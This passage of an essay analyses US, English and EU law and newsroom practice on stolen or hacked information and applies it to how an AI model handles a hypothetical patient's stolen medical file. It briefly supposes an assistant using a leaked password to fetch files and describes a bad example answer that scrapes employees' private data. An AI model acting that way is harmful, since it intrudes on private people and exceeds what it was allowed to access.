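In the summer of 1965, two former employees of Senator Thomas Dodd entered his office without permission, sometimes with help from two of his current staff. They copied documents from his files, put the originals back and gave the copies to the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, who knew how they had obtained them. Anderson and Drew Pearson published articles based on the copies. In *Dodd v. Pearson* (1968), a federal trial court held the columnists liable for conversion, which roughly means treating someone else's property as your own. It reasoned that a person who knowingly receives and uses wrongfully taken property is liable along with the taker.

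The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Pearson v. Dodd* (1969). The originals were back before the office opened, so Dodd had not lost the use of them, and the information wasn't of a kind the law protects as property, such as a literary work or a commercial plan. The court also refused to hold people liable for receiving information from an intruder. It thought a person who turned down an eavesdropper's secrets might "play the nobler part", but making someone pay damages for merely listening would put too much strain on human weakness.

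The court judged the intrusion and the publication separately, which is a more useful point for a rule about assistants. An intruder should generally be liable whatever the documents contain, while a publisher's liability for exposing private facts depends on whether those facts are really private, regardless of how anyone obtained them. Judge Tamm agreed with the result but noted the irony that courts would suppress the same evidence if the police had obtained it this way.

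A 2019 ruling protected asking for stolen documents as well as receiving them, although asking looks worse. Russian military intelligence had hacked the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, in April 2016. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked and stolen documents, asked the hackers' online persona for new material and released more than 20,000 emails and other documents three days before the party's convention. The DNC sued Russia, WikiLeaks and several people linked to Donald Trump's campaign. *Trade Secret Claims Related to Hacking of DNC's Computers Dismissed With Prejudice* (Fuga, 2019) reports that the claims against Russia failed because foreign states are generally immune from such suits.

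Judge Koeltl dismissed the claims against WikiLeaks for a different reason. According to the Caselaw Access Project's text of the opinion, WikiLeaks had requested documents that the hackers had already stolen, but had not asked them to steal any. Koeltl reasoned that if this made WikiLeaks a conspirator, any journalist who published an article based on stolen information would be one too. The DNC also argued that its donor lists and fundraising strategies were trade secrets, but he thought the newsworthiness of the documents as a whole far outweighed the DNC's interest in keeping those secrets. This is one trial judge's ruling, and the difference between requesting stolen documents and encouraging theft is small, because a website that keeps asking a hacker for new material may give the hacker a reason to steal more.

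A promise of confidentiality can remove the protection for disclosing information that someone else stole. In December 1996, a Florida couple used a police scanner to record a conference call between Republican leaders, including John Boehner and Newt Gingrich, who was under investigation by the House Ethics Committee. The couple first took the tape to a congresswoman, whose office returned it in its unopened envelope. They then gave it to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the Ethics Committee, who listened to it and played it to two reporters.

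In *Boehner v. McDermott* (2007), five of nine D.C. Circuit judges held that the First Amendment did not protect McDermott, because members of the committee accept a duty not to share evidence outside it and that duty covered the tape. He owed Boehner $60,000 in damages plus legal fees. The couple who had made the recording were fined $500.

But one of those five, Judge Griffith, agreed with the four dissenters that *Bartnicki* would otherwise have protected McDermott. A majority of the court therefore thought that knowing about the interception did not remove that protection. An earlier panel had compared McDermott to someone who accepts a diamond ring from a thief. Judge Sentelle replied that every newspaper reader also knew where the tape came from, so by that reasoning nobody in the United States could discuss what was on it.

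### Fields where knowledge binds the recipient

Under the English law on breach of confidence, people who never promised to keep information secret can still have a duty to do so, provided they have notice that it is confidential. Lord Goff explained this in 1988 in the *Spycatcher* litigation. His examples include an obviously confidential document that an electric fan blows out of a window into a crowded street, and a private diary that a passer-by picks up.

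A medical record is at least as obviously confidential as a diary. Someone who opens a page of Dana's file could have a duty to keep it confidential even if they know nothing about the break-in, because they can see what it is. The duty normally ends once the information is public, as it did with *Spycatcher*, and a stronger public interest in disclosure can override it. Even with these limits, a person in England who knowingly receives a confidential document generally has to justify disclosing it, whereas in the United States the justification has to come from whoever wants to punish publication of a public matter.

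American trade secret law is also strict with recipients. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company can be liable for acquiring a secret if it knows or has reason to know that somebody obtained it by improper means, such as theft or bribery. The same test applies when the company uses or discloses the secret, so a company that innocently bought a customer list can't safely keep using it after the owner writes to say that an employee stole it. A diagnosis like Dana's would rarely qualify, because a trade secret has to have economic value that comes from its secrecy, but the terms her clinic negotiates with insurers might.

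UK law goes further and makes some recipients criminally liable. Section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain or disclose personal data without the consent of the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The offence also covers keeping the data without that consent after obtaining it. A person who received Dana's file innocently could commit the offence later by finding out what the file was and keeping it.

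The relevant consent is the clinic's, not Dana's. The Act provides defences, including one for someone who reasonably believed that the controller would have consented if it had known the circumstances. Another covers journalists who act with a view to publication and reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest.

The trade secret and UK rules suggest that a recipient's position can change once they learn that information was stolen. A user might paste an unlabelled spreadsheet into a chat, ask an assistant for a summary and mention ten minutes later that the data came from the clinic hack. Under these laws' standard, the earlier summary may have been innocent, but a later request to save the spreadsheet or extract more names from it would not be.

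### Data protection and unlawful training

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs its own lawful basis for everything it does with personal data, from collecting it to deleting it, even if someone else stole the data. The GDPR doesn't cover an individual's purely personal or household activities, so it might not apply to Dana's partner, but it would apply to an insurer.

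Article 14 requires an organisation that gets personal data from anywhere except the person concerned to tell that person what kinds of data it has, why it has them and where they came from, usually within a month. An insurer that downloaded Dana's file would have to tell her that it got it from a site of stolen medical records. The main exception covers cases where informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, which matters a great deal to developers who have collected web pages about millions of people they can't contact.

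Health data get extra protection, but one of the exceptions depends on who made the data public. Organisations may be able to process health data that the person has "manifestly made public". Dana did that when she gave her interview, but not when a hacker posted her file, even if more people read the file than the newspaper.

A harder question is what happens when a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully and somebody then uses the model. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, considered this at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes three scenarios:

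- **The model retains personal data and its developer runs it.** Regulators should decide case by case whether the unlawful training affects the later use. If the developer relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires weighing them against the interests of the people in the data, the earlier breach is part of the balance.
- **The model retains personal data and another company runs it.** Regulators should consider whether that company made an appropriate assessment of how the developer had built the model, including where the data came from and whether a court or regulator had found a breach.
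- **The developer anonymises the model before anyone runs it.** If running the model then involves no personal data from training, the earlier breach should not affect the lawfulness of that use.

A company that deploys someone else's model is in effect a recipient of information, with a duty to investigate where it came from. The American wiretap law, as Rehnquist pointed out, imposes no such duty. Alston & Bird's *EU Regulators Outline GDPR Requirements for AI Web Scraping* warns business customers that they can face enforcement if they do not investigate.

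Under a strict theory of taint, one stolen file in the training data would condemn the whole model. The EDPB is more generous to anonymised models. It lets the developer keep a model that may be slightly better because of the theft, as long as nobody can get Dana's diagnosis out of it. That seems right if the aim is to protect Dana, but less so if the aim is to stop developers profiting from their own breach. Regulators can still punish the breach. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists fines, temporary limits on processing and erasure of the unlawfully processed data among their powers.

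Anonymisation is a demanding condition, though, because the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, deliberately or through ordinary questions, has to be insignificant. The IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's regulator, reports that the EDPB adopted new guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. The guidelines take account of *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for every organisation that receives them.

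At the same meeting, the Board adopted a draft of *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (EDPB, 2026), which was open for consultation until 30 October. The law firm Sidley (2026) explains that the draft also applies to organisations that acquire datasets scraped by others. The EDPB (2026) suggests safeguards that include leaving out certain categories of data, which is a content rule, and excluding certain sources by default, which is a provenance rule. A developer would need both to deal properly with Dana's case, because a filter for health data could miss a stolen file of home addresses, and a list of blocked sites could miss a copy of the clinic's files on an ordinary forum.

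Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* explains that under the draft, collecting sensitive data by accident isn't automatically unlawful if the developer has concrete safeguards before, during and after training. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the EDPB with admitting that developers may not know what they have collected and that models can't easily unlearn it, but objects that the draft's requirements don't always reflect those admissions. The objection is fair, because a developer that never knew it had Dana's file can hardly tell her where the file came from.

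American copyright law has also treated acquisition and use separately. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on copyrighted books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The ruling doesn't show that training on the clinic's files would be acceptable, because medical records, unlike books, aren't written for strangers to read. But it does show that a developer can be liable for how it acquired data even when a court approves of how it used the data.

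### Which role an assistant plays

None of these laws treats software as a person, so if an assistant misuses Dana's file, the user, the developer or the company that deployed the assistant is legally responsible. The roles can still guide how an assistant should behave if one of them fits.

When a user uploads a stolen file, it is natural to compare the AI assistant to a tool such as a photocopier, which nobody blames for what people copy. Companies' terms often presume that users have the right to share what they upload. The GDPR has a version of this idea in the "processor", a business that handles data only on someone else's instructions. The comparison with a tool works well when the assistant translates a page that the user has already read.

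Comparing the assistant to a photocopier works badly once the assistant adds something. Suppose the user has 10,000 pages of patient records and asks which patients work at the local school. The assistant's answer would give the user a list they didn't have before. An assistant can also take account of a heading that reads "stolen patient records", which a photocopier can't do. A human translator who read that heading would be a knowing recipient. And a company that trains on the conversation for its own benefit is no longer just following the user's instructions, so it can't call itself only a processor when it does that training.

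Treating the assistant as a recipient fixes some of this, because its behaviour can then depend on evidence of the theft in the file or from the user. But recipients can usually choose whether to read what they are sent. The congresswoman's office could return the envelope unopened, while an assistant has the text in its context window as soon as the user pastes it. It is also hard to say who knows that the information was stolen. The warning sign may appear in a single conversation that no employee ever reads, while the same model may be helping thousands of other users who have never heard of the clinic. Lawyers have ways of attributing an employee's knowledge to a company, but these may not apply to a model because it is not an employee.

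The recipient's role doesn't determine what to do, either. The columnists in *Pearson* could read and publish material they knew was stolen, but Lord Goff's passer-by has to keep quiet about the diary. A solicitor whom Dana hires to sue the clinic also knowingly receives a stolen record, but with her consent.

The assistant plays a more active part when it finds the file by searching. Its role resembles that of WikiLeaks when it asked for documents the hackers already had, except that the user makes the request and the assistant carries it out. Koeltl's ruling would support a search for documents about a political party much more than a search for one woman's diagnosis. An assistant that can operate a browser could go further and use a password from another leak to log in and get the files. That would be a new acquisition, and a user who asked for it would no longer be merely a recipient.

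An assistant can seem like a publisher when it passes on what it found. People who want to know whether their clinic overcharged them have the same interest in the answer whether they read it in a newspaper or ask an assistant. But an editor decides once, for everybody, and can be held to that decision. An assistant writes a separate answer for each person, so it might use the same file to tell one user about the overcharging, which is a matter of public concern, and to tell a landlord that a tenant is ill, which is not.

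It is also unclear whether American courts will protect a model's answers as they protect a newspaper's. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even full protection would only stop the state from punishing anyone for the answer. Editors often hold back stolen material that they could lawfully print.

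It makes more sense to assign a role to each act than to the assistant as a whole. In one conversation, the assistant can translate a page as a tool would, search for the rest of the file as WikiLeaks did, and then reveal Dana's diagnosis to someone who didn't have it, as a publisher would. The case for refusing gets stronger with each step, because each gives the user more that they could not easily have got alone.

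Stolen information in training data is a separate case, because the user may have done nothing questionable. If someone asks who Dana is and the model repeats a diagnosis it learned from the clinic's stolen file, the user uploaded nothing and didn't ask for anything stolen. Only the people who chose the training data could have checked where the file came from. They had plenty of warning if it came from a site that advertised itself as a dump of hacked records, but almost none if it was an unlabelled copy on a document-sharing site.

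*Boehner* suggests one case in which none of these comparisons matters much. Suppose the clinic itself uses an assistant to answer patients' questions. The clinic promised Dana confidentiality before the break-in, so its assistant should not give her diagnosis to a stranger, whether the record comes from the clinic's own database or from the hacker's website.

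## How newsrooms decide about hacked and leaked material

Editors have handled material like the clinic's files for decades. American law usually lets them publish stolen documents on matters of public concern if they had no part in the theft, so the decision is mostly theirs. They have never agreed on a rule for it. Newspapers have published some hacked documents and withheld others that looked much the same, and critics suspect that politics explains the difference.

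### The Pentagon Papers and the Sony emails

In 1971, the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg gave The New York Times a secret government history of the Vietnam War, now known as the Pentagon Papers, and the paper published articles and long extracts. Ellsberg had legitimate access to the history, so this was a leak. Jonathan Peters writes in the Columbia Journalism Review that Ellsberg wanted to expose what he considered irresponsible escalation of an unwinnable war. The case for publishing was that the documents showed the government had secretly expanded the war. Journalists still cite the Pentagon Papers when someone proposes a ban on publishing stolen material, because a ban would have kept them out of print.

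The Sony emails were hacked, and much less of the material was about public affairs. In 2014, hackers believed to have ties to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and posted its private files online, apparently because the studio had made a comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader. Dean Baquet, then the executive editor of the Times, said the paper would report specific material only after other outlets had covered it. That kept the Times from being the first to expose anything, but it left the decision to publish first to whichever outlet cared least about privacy.

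Gawker, a gossip and news site, built a separate website for the stolen Sony files. Its lead reporter argued that they showed how a huge public company worked and who ran it. Gawker's sister site Jezebel used them for a story about what a Sony executive had bought on Amazon. The screenwriter Aaron Sorkin called the coverage "morally treasonous and spectacularly dishonorable". Margaret Sullivan, who handled readers' complaints at the New York Times, thought two executives' racially tinged jokes about President Obama's taste in films were worth reporting, but an insult about Angelina Jolie was not. Both came from the same theft, so she was judging the material by its content.

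### The Democratic emails of 2016

In 2016, Russian hackers stole emails from the DNC and from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and WikiLeaks published both sets. Podesta had received a fake security warning, and a technician who reportedly meant to call it illegitimate wrote "legitimate" instead. The hackers got about 60,000 of Podesta's emails as a result.

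Some of the stories that followed were plainly of interest to voters. The DNC emails showed that party officials preferred Clinton to her rival Bernie Sanders, and the party's chairwoman resigned. Podesta's emails showed what Clinton had said in paid speeches to banks. But reporters also wrote about Podesta's advice on making risotto. According to Peters, the mainstream press left out the Social Security and credit card numbers that WikiLeaks had posted.

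Editors defended the coverage as newsworthy. Martin Baron, who ran The Washington Post, said its standard was whether the emails contained information "genuinely relevant" to voters. Baquet said that being manipulated would trouble him a little, but that withholding accurate information voters needed would trouble him more.

That December, three Times reporters wrote that every major publication, including their own, had become "a de facto instrument of Russian intelligence". One of them, Scott Shane, told Peters that colleagues had since been debating, without agreement, whether a source's motives should affect the decision to publish. The paper usually judged only the information, and Shane worried that foreign intelligence services could count on this.

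Some newsrooms did change their approach. Sullivan, in *How should journalists report on data hacks?*, reports Baquet's conclusion that a paper should work as hard to find the source and the motive as it does on the information itself. BuzzFeed News revised its guidelines so that reporters would treat the hacker's intention as a major part of the story and "maintain a high bar for news value". Kathleen Carroll, who ran the Associated Press in 2016, told a 2024 panel that she was struck by how small many of the stories now looked. The panel is described in the Ethics & Journalism Initiative's *Received Hacked Info?*

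### Twitter and the laptop

Twitter's position in 2020 resembled an AI company's more than a newspaper's does, because Twitter had to apply one rule to millions of posts. That October, weeks before the presidential election, the New York Post published a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter that drew on emails said to come from a laptop dropped off at a repair shop. Twitter blocked links to the story, citing a rule that "prohibits the use of our service to distribute content obtained without authorization", as quoted in The Week's *Twitter announces 'stunning policy reversal' after New York Post article block*.

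This provenance rule was so broad that, read literally, it would have covered the Pentagon Papers. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, defended its purpose in posts that The Week (2020) reprinted, saying the company had adopted it in 2018 to discourage hacks and limit the harm from exposing private information. But she changed it the day after the block. *Twitter pulls back on key policy after N.Y. Post firestorm* (Wagner, 2020) reported that Twitter would now remove hacked content only if hackers, or people acting in concert with them, shared it directly, and would label other posts. Gadde wanted to avoid unintended consequences for journalists and whistleblowers (MPR News, *Twitter changes hacked content rules after Biden story furor*, 2020). Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, also conceded that "straight blocking" of links had been wrong (DW, *Twitter backs down in NY Post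 Hunter Biden row*).

Twitter's new rule depended on who shared the material. It barred a hacker from posting an email but let a stranger post the same email with a label. Although this replaced most of Twitter's rule about how material was obtained, the company at first kept blocking the Post story under a rule about content. A spokesman said the story contained private personal information, which a separate policy prohibited, according to Verdict.

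Twitter had also been wrong about the provenance, or at least unable to know it. A Washington Post analysis nearly two years later confirmed that many of the emails were authentic and found no evidence of a hack. Many newspapers had hesitated for the same reason as Twitter. The reliability of a provenance rule depends on what people know when they apply it, and in the last weeks of an election they may know very little.

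### The Vance dossier

In July 2024, someone using the name "Robert" emailed Politico from an AOL account and offered documents from inside Donald Trump's campaign. They included a 271-page file on JD Vance, with a section on his "potential vulnerabilities", dated months before Trump chose him as his running mate. The Post and the Times received similar material. When Politico asked where the documents came from, Robert advised its reporters not to be curious about that. Trump's campaign then said that Iran had hacked it. US agencies later blamed Iran too, and Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers had also sent stolen material to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, who apparently did not reply.

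Two people had confirmed the file was genuine, but none of the three outlets published it. Politico's spokesman said questions about the documents' origin were more newsworthy than their contents, according to ABC News' *News outlets were leaked insider material from the Trump campaign*. The Post's spokesperson said the paper considered authenticity, the source's motives and the public interest. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, said in a report carried by the Anchorage Daily News that the provenance of hacked material "does matter", but that the paper had no blanket ban. He also said the file, a compilation of public records and old statements, "didn't seem fresh or new enough". The Times declined to explain its decision.

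Independent writers disagreed too. Judd Legum refused to publish the material in his newsletter, Popular Information, because doing so would violate privacy and might encourage more crime. He had experienced such a violation himself, since some of his own emails had been in Podesta's account. In September, Ken Klippenstein published the dossier with Vance's home address in it, and redacted the address only afterwards. His host, Substack, defended him in *Journalists must be free to publish leaked documents*, arguing that the 2016 emails, the laptop and the dossier had all deserved coverage, but it objected to publishing the address.

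### Mamdani's college application

The next year, the Times used hacked material about another politician. According to Indignity's *Hack journalism*, a hacker had stolen the personal information of 2.5 million people who had applied to Columbia University, and told Bloomberg that the aim was to find evidence that the university favoured nonwhite applicants. One applicant was Zohran Mamdani, who had just won the Democratic primary for mayor of New York. In 2009, as a high school student, he had ticked both "Asian" and "Black or African American" on his application, which Columbia rejected. Mamdani, who is of Indian descent and was born in Uganda, told the Times that the available boxes didn't capture his background.

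The Times got the hacked information through an intermediary. It promised him anonymity and described him as an academic who opposed affirmative action. Columbia Journalism Review's *Times Mamdani Article Using Hacked Documents from White Supremacist Draws Outcry* (2025) identified him as a promoter of white supremacist views. The Times later added that he often wrote about IQ and race. Kelly McBride, an ethics specialist at the Poynter Institute, understood why the paper ran the story but thought it should have told readers about the hack much earlier in the article.

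Patrick Healy, the editor responsible for standards at the Times, answered that what mattered most was "whether the information was true and factual". Mamdani had confirmed the information, and Healy considered it relevant to the public. Healy also questioned on what basis critics decided whether a story about a politician was important. That is a fair question, but editors have to make that decision every day, and Healy's own defence depends on his judgment that the information was relevant to the public.

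The Times also had a less principled reason to move quickly. Tani (2025), in *Times pushed ahead to avoid being scooped on Mamdani Columbia story*, reported that the newspaper knew a conservative journalist was working on the same material. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Responsibly Report on Hacks and Disinformation* treats such competition as part of the business, so it advises newsrooms on how to cover hacks instead of asking them not to.

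### Codes and cases in 2026

In March 2026, a pro-Iran group called Handala claimed to have broken into the personal email of Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, and posted photographs and messages. Fortune (2026) reported that many of the records were more than ten years old. Bloomberg Government's *Patel Photos, Emails Among Details Leaked by Pro-Iran Group* (2026) mostly described the material by category, such as travel details, loyalty account numbers and letters to leasing agents. Readers could learn how serious the breach was without reading Patel's family correspondence.

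Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (2026) has an unusually explicit rule about how material was obtained. Journalists must not publish material that anyone obtained by intercepting messages, removing documents without authorisation or accessing digital information without consent. The rule allows exceptions in the public interest, which includes exposing crime, protecting health and preventing the public from being misled. Journalists who rely on this exception must be able to show that publication was proportionate and explain how they decided at the time. If somebody else obtained the information by subterfuge, journalists must consult the managing editor and the lawyers at once.

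Under this code, whether a story needs justification depends on how the material was obtained. The Pentagon Papers would fall under the ban but very probably qualify for the exception. The risotto recipe in John Podesta's hacked emails would also fall under the ban, but would not qualify. A recipe that a cook shared willingly would need no justification.

### What editors think should decide

While the Vance file was still unpublished, the political reporter Marc Caputo argued in The Bulwark that a story only has to be true and newsworthy. He thinks a campaign's view of its own candidate is news even if every fact in the file is already public, because readers can see which facts worried the campaign and which it missed. He accepts that editors don't want to reward hackers or help a hostile government. But the side that suffers from a hack will always accuse reporters of serving an enemy,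 and he doesn't think reporters should decide whether a true story is fair to a politician. David Folkenflik of NPR told Peters that information about crimes doesn't usually come from "virtuous nuns and librarians", so newsrooms that required respectable sources would also miss many good stories.

A hacker who chooses the victim also chooses which facts come out. In 2016, US officials believed that Russia had taken Republican emails as well, but nobody had leaked any. Even if every story about Clinton's campaign had been true and newsworthy, voters would still have seen only one side's private correspondence. Caputo's test applies to one story at a time, so it can't detect this imbalance.

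The best argument for considering motive comes from Richard Tofel, a former president of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, who said that running whatever the hackers send "turns the Iranians into the editor". But people who say that motive matters may mean different things. Peters treats motive as evidence. His proposed rule leaves out the source's identity, motives and methods, but an editor can still consider them when judging whether a document is genuine and how valuable it is to the public. A bad motive is then a reason to check the document more carefully, and it matters much less once the checks are done.

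McBride goes further, saying in 2024 that a source's motives needn't be pure, but that an attempt to undermine the stability of the whole country would be "a bridge too far". This could exclude an important, fully verified document. Ben Smith, who edited BuzzFeed News in 2016, objects to journalists deciding that patriotism requires them to keep secrets, and would judge Iran's motives by the same standard as any other source's. His objection seems to me only partly right. It is a good reason not to defer to governments, but it doesn't address the point about one-sided disclosure.

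Sources' motives are also often unclear, according to *Hacked, Leaked, Reported* (Di Salvo, 2026), which draws on interviews with journalists in the US, Europe and the UK who regularly work with hacked material. Nobody at Politico knew who Robert was when the emails arrived.

Politico judged the dossier's origin more newsworthy than its contents. Thomas Rid, a cybersecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins, agreed that a foreign attempt to influence the election was bigger news than the dossier. Smith had reached a similar conclusion about the Russian hack in 2016. But this doesn't fully explain why a newspaper should withhold the contents, since it can print both stories. A defender could point to 2016, when, as Clinton's spokesman Brian Fallon complained, concern about the hacking quickly gave way to fascination with the emails.

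### Four factors that the disputes run together

Arguments about these cases often shift between four questions: whether the material was hacked or leaked, whether a foreign state took it, whether it is authentic, and whether the public needs it. The table lists the answers to the first three for each case, along with what most large outlets did.

| Material | Hack or leak | Who took it | Confirmed at the time? | Main decision |
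|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Papers | Leak | An analyst with access | Yes | Published |
| Sony emails | Hack | Hackers linked to North Korea | Largely undisputed | Widely reported |
| Democratic emails | Hack | Russian intelligence | Clinton's campaign refused to confirm them | Widely reported |
| Biden laptop | Unclear | Unclear | No | Mostly held back |
| Vance dossier | Hack | Iran, according to US agencies | Yes | Held back |
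| Mamdani's form | Hack | A hacker with a political aim | Yes, by Mamdani | Published by the Times |

None of the other columns predicts the last one. Editors published material hacked by one foreign state but withheld material hacked by another. They reported emails that the campaign wouldn't confirm but withheld a dossier that two people had confirmed. Nearly everyone accepts that material must be authentic to be published, but authenticity alone doesn't show that a story deserves to run.

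The distinction between a hack and a leak is of limited help. James Ball, a former editor at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, says in GIJN's *Working With Hackers* that it is "never a clean one". Many countries' laws treat opening data for an unauthorized purpose as computer misuse, even if the person is allowed to see the data. A clinic receptionist who looked up Dana's file out of spite and posted it would usually be called a leaker, but Dana would probably feel as wronged as if a hacker had done it.

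A foreign state's involvement could also harm the public, because the theft may be part of an attempt to change an election. It adds little to the harm the victim suffers. Dana would have the same complaint about an assistant that repeated her diagnosis whether Iran or a teenager had posted it.

Newsrooms decide mainly on public interest, which can justify publishing material even if it was obtained wrongly. Ball thinks that data stolen for ransom should meet a higher public-interest threshold, and that readers should be told about the ransom. The conclusion about research on hacked datasets was very similar, in that the data's origin raised the standard for using it but didn't alone determine whether it could be used.

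### Whether one rule explains 2016 and 2024

Large newspapers covered the Democratic emails for months in 2016 but chose not to publish the Vance dossier in 2024. The political writer Brian Beutler argued that outlets such as the Times owed readers either equally frenzied coverage of Trump's campaign or an apology for 2016. Editors replied that the dossier contained little that was new. Jon Allsop, in Columbia Journalism Review's *Should the media report on hacked campaign documents?* (2024), added that WikiLeaks had already made the Clinton emails public, while the dossier's source was offering it privately.

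Peters's rule is worth testing because he wrote it before the second case arose. It lets a newsroom publish accurate private material that passes three tests. The public must have good reason to care about the subject, readers must have no other way to learn what they need, and publication must do more good than harm. Clinton's speeches to banks and the emails about Sanders pass all three. The email about risotto fails the first test. Most of the Vance dossier fails the second, since anyone could look up his old remarks about Trump.

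So one rule can justify both the serious coverage of 2016 and the refusal to reprint the dossier, but not everything that newspapers did in either year. They should have printed much less in 2016. In 2024, they could have reported which of Vance's weaknesses the campaign had listed, since nobody could learn that from public records. Jesse Eisinger of ProPublica made roughly this criticism, and said the outlets had "overlearned the lesson of 2016".

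In 2016, Caputo helped write a Politico story based on hacked research that the Democrats' congressional campaign committee had done on its own candidates in Florida. The Vance dossier was also a party's hacked research on its own candidate, and it was also offered to Politico. Novelty can't easily explain why only the Florida research deserved a story. Most likely, Politico's standards had changed. Editors may learn from experience, but if they do, they should tell readers what the new standard is, as Caputo asked.

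The Mamdani story made the Times's position harder to defend. Techdirt's *The New York Times Runs Interference For A Racist* accused the paper of a double standard, and Moynihan, in *Who's Afraid of Zohran Mamdani?*, contrasted the story with the caution editors had expressed a year earlier. A rule of publishing what is "true, new and about a candidate" would produce both decisions, because the boxes Mamdani ticked were new information and Vance's old remarks were not. But under that rule the hacker's motive is irrelevant, and editors could publish almost any unknown detail about a politician. The form would probably fail Peters's rule, since it is hard to say why voters needed to see it.

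Coverage in 2016 and 2025 hurt Democrats, caution in 2020 helped one, and caution in 2024 helped a Republican. These decisions don't prove political bias, because six cases with different editors and documents are too few to separate bias from changing standards, competition and bad judgment. They show that a test with several unweighted factors, like the Post's, can justify nearly any decision. At the 2024 panel, Sullivan and the publisher Jacob Weisberg called for neutral principles that would apply across episodes. Allsop thinks blanket rules won't work and prefers to judge each hack separately.

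### What an assistant can take from editors

An editor who decides case by case has time and help. Times reporters took the hacked form to Mamdani, who confirmed it and explained what he had meant. According to Fox News, Healy said the paper doesn't rely solely on stolen information when it decides to publish. An assistant that finds Dana's file can't phone her. Even if it could, the call might do harm by telling her that a stranger had been asking about her health.

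The Times had only one person to consider, a candidate for mayor, but the stolen Columbia data covered 2.5 million applicants, nearly all of them private people. A user could ask an assistant about any of them, perhaps a colleague or a former girlfriend. The public-interest exception that newsrooms often rely on would hardly ever apply. An assistant that followed the Guardian's code would therefore refuse to disclose hacked personal details in most cases, even though the exception might let a newspaper print some of the same files.

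Redaction carries over better, because an assistant can remove names and addresses from a long document in seconds. It could have caught Vance's home address before publication. An assistant can also describe material by category, as Bloomberg did with Patel's emails. This needs care with health records, because telling an employer that Dana's file contains "letters from a cancer clinic" would reveal nearly as much as showing them the letters.

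Editors also have to defend their choices in public. Healy did so for the Mamdani story, and the Times added to its description of the source after readers complained. When an assistant tells a landlord about Dana's illness, only the landlord sees the answer, so nobody else can complain about it, and the assistant may give the same answer to the next landlord.

Reporters use assistants, which is a reason not to copy Twitter's original ban. In 2022, activists hacked Colombia's prosecutors and took files that included seven million emails. Journalists used the emails to investigate the drug trade, after archivists had worked through the data to reduce the danger to informants and witnesses. An assistant that refused to handle hacked files would be useless for that work. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, which led the investigation, limits access to ransomware data to people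 who can show that they are journalists, and labels the files with their origin. An assistant can read such a label but usually can't verify that a user is a journalist. It can still consider what the user wants from the files. A list of every case in which the clinic billed twice for the same operation would be useful to a reporter and needn't name any patients, but sharing Dana's page would expose her no matter who asked for it.

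## What published rules for assistants say about the origin of information

An AI company has to decide in advance how its model should handle files that nobody at the company will ever see, and some companies publish those decisions. OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft published one too in September 2026. These documents describe how a company wants its models to behave. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well they do.

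The Model Spec of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) contains the two rules that matter most for Dana's file. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention changes about teenagers, false premises and the model's limits in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, but none to these rules. A larger revision followed on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the older text and found many passages moved or reworded, but judged the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

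### Private details stay private after a leak

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, the assistant must refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, "even if the information is available somewhere online". Neither users nor developers can switch the rule off, because OpenAI places it at what it calls the root level. The rule gives public figures less protection, allowing the assistant to share facts about them that are generally public and unlikely to do harm. In one example, the assistant can give a user in Toronto the phone number of the mayor's office but not the mayor's personal mobile number.

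This rule depends mostly on the content of the information. Dana isn't a public figure and her diagnosis is sensitive, so the assistant should refuse to tell a stranger about it, whether it found the diagnosis in the hacked file or in the court record. Neither the theft nor the fact that anyone can download the file affects the case for refusing.

In a longer example, a user who wants to propose a business partnership to an invented company, Acme, asks for a list of its employees with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI's approved answer withholds the private details and suggests another way to approach the company. OpenAI notes that the answer leaves out such information "even if they've leaked online".

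OpenAI also gives two examples of wrong answers to the same request. One is a flat refusal, which would deny the user legitimate help. In the other, the assistant collects names from LinkedIn, guesses email addresses, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and looks up home addresses on Chicago's property map before starting on the Social Security numbers. The home addresses are as off limits as a leaked Social Security number, even though the property map is a public record.

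Origin can still matter because one sentence in the rule makes privacy depend "in part on context". If Dana has described her illness in a newspaper interview, an assistant could reasonably conclude that the diagnosis is no longer private. That conclusion could rest on the information's origin, since Dana chose to publish it, but it could also rest only on the fact that thousands of people have read the interview.

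OpenAI's rule on sensitive personal data is stricter than the codes most newsrooms use. It classes such data as restricted content and allows no "good cause" exception. A reporter who asks what a clinic's files reveal about a named patient gets the same refusal as a curious neighbour. A paramedic who asks what drugs the patient takes would probably be refused too. The assistant is also told to try to prevent imminent harm, but both rules are root rules, and when two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

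### The exception for what users supply

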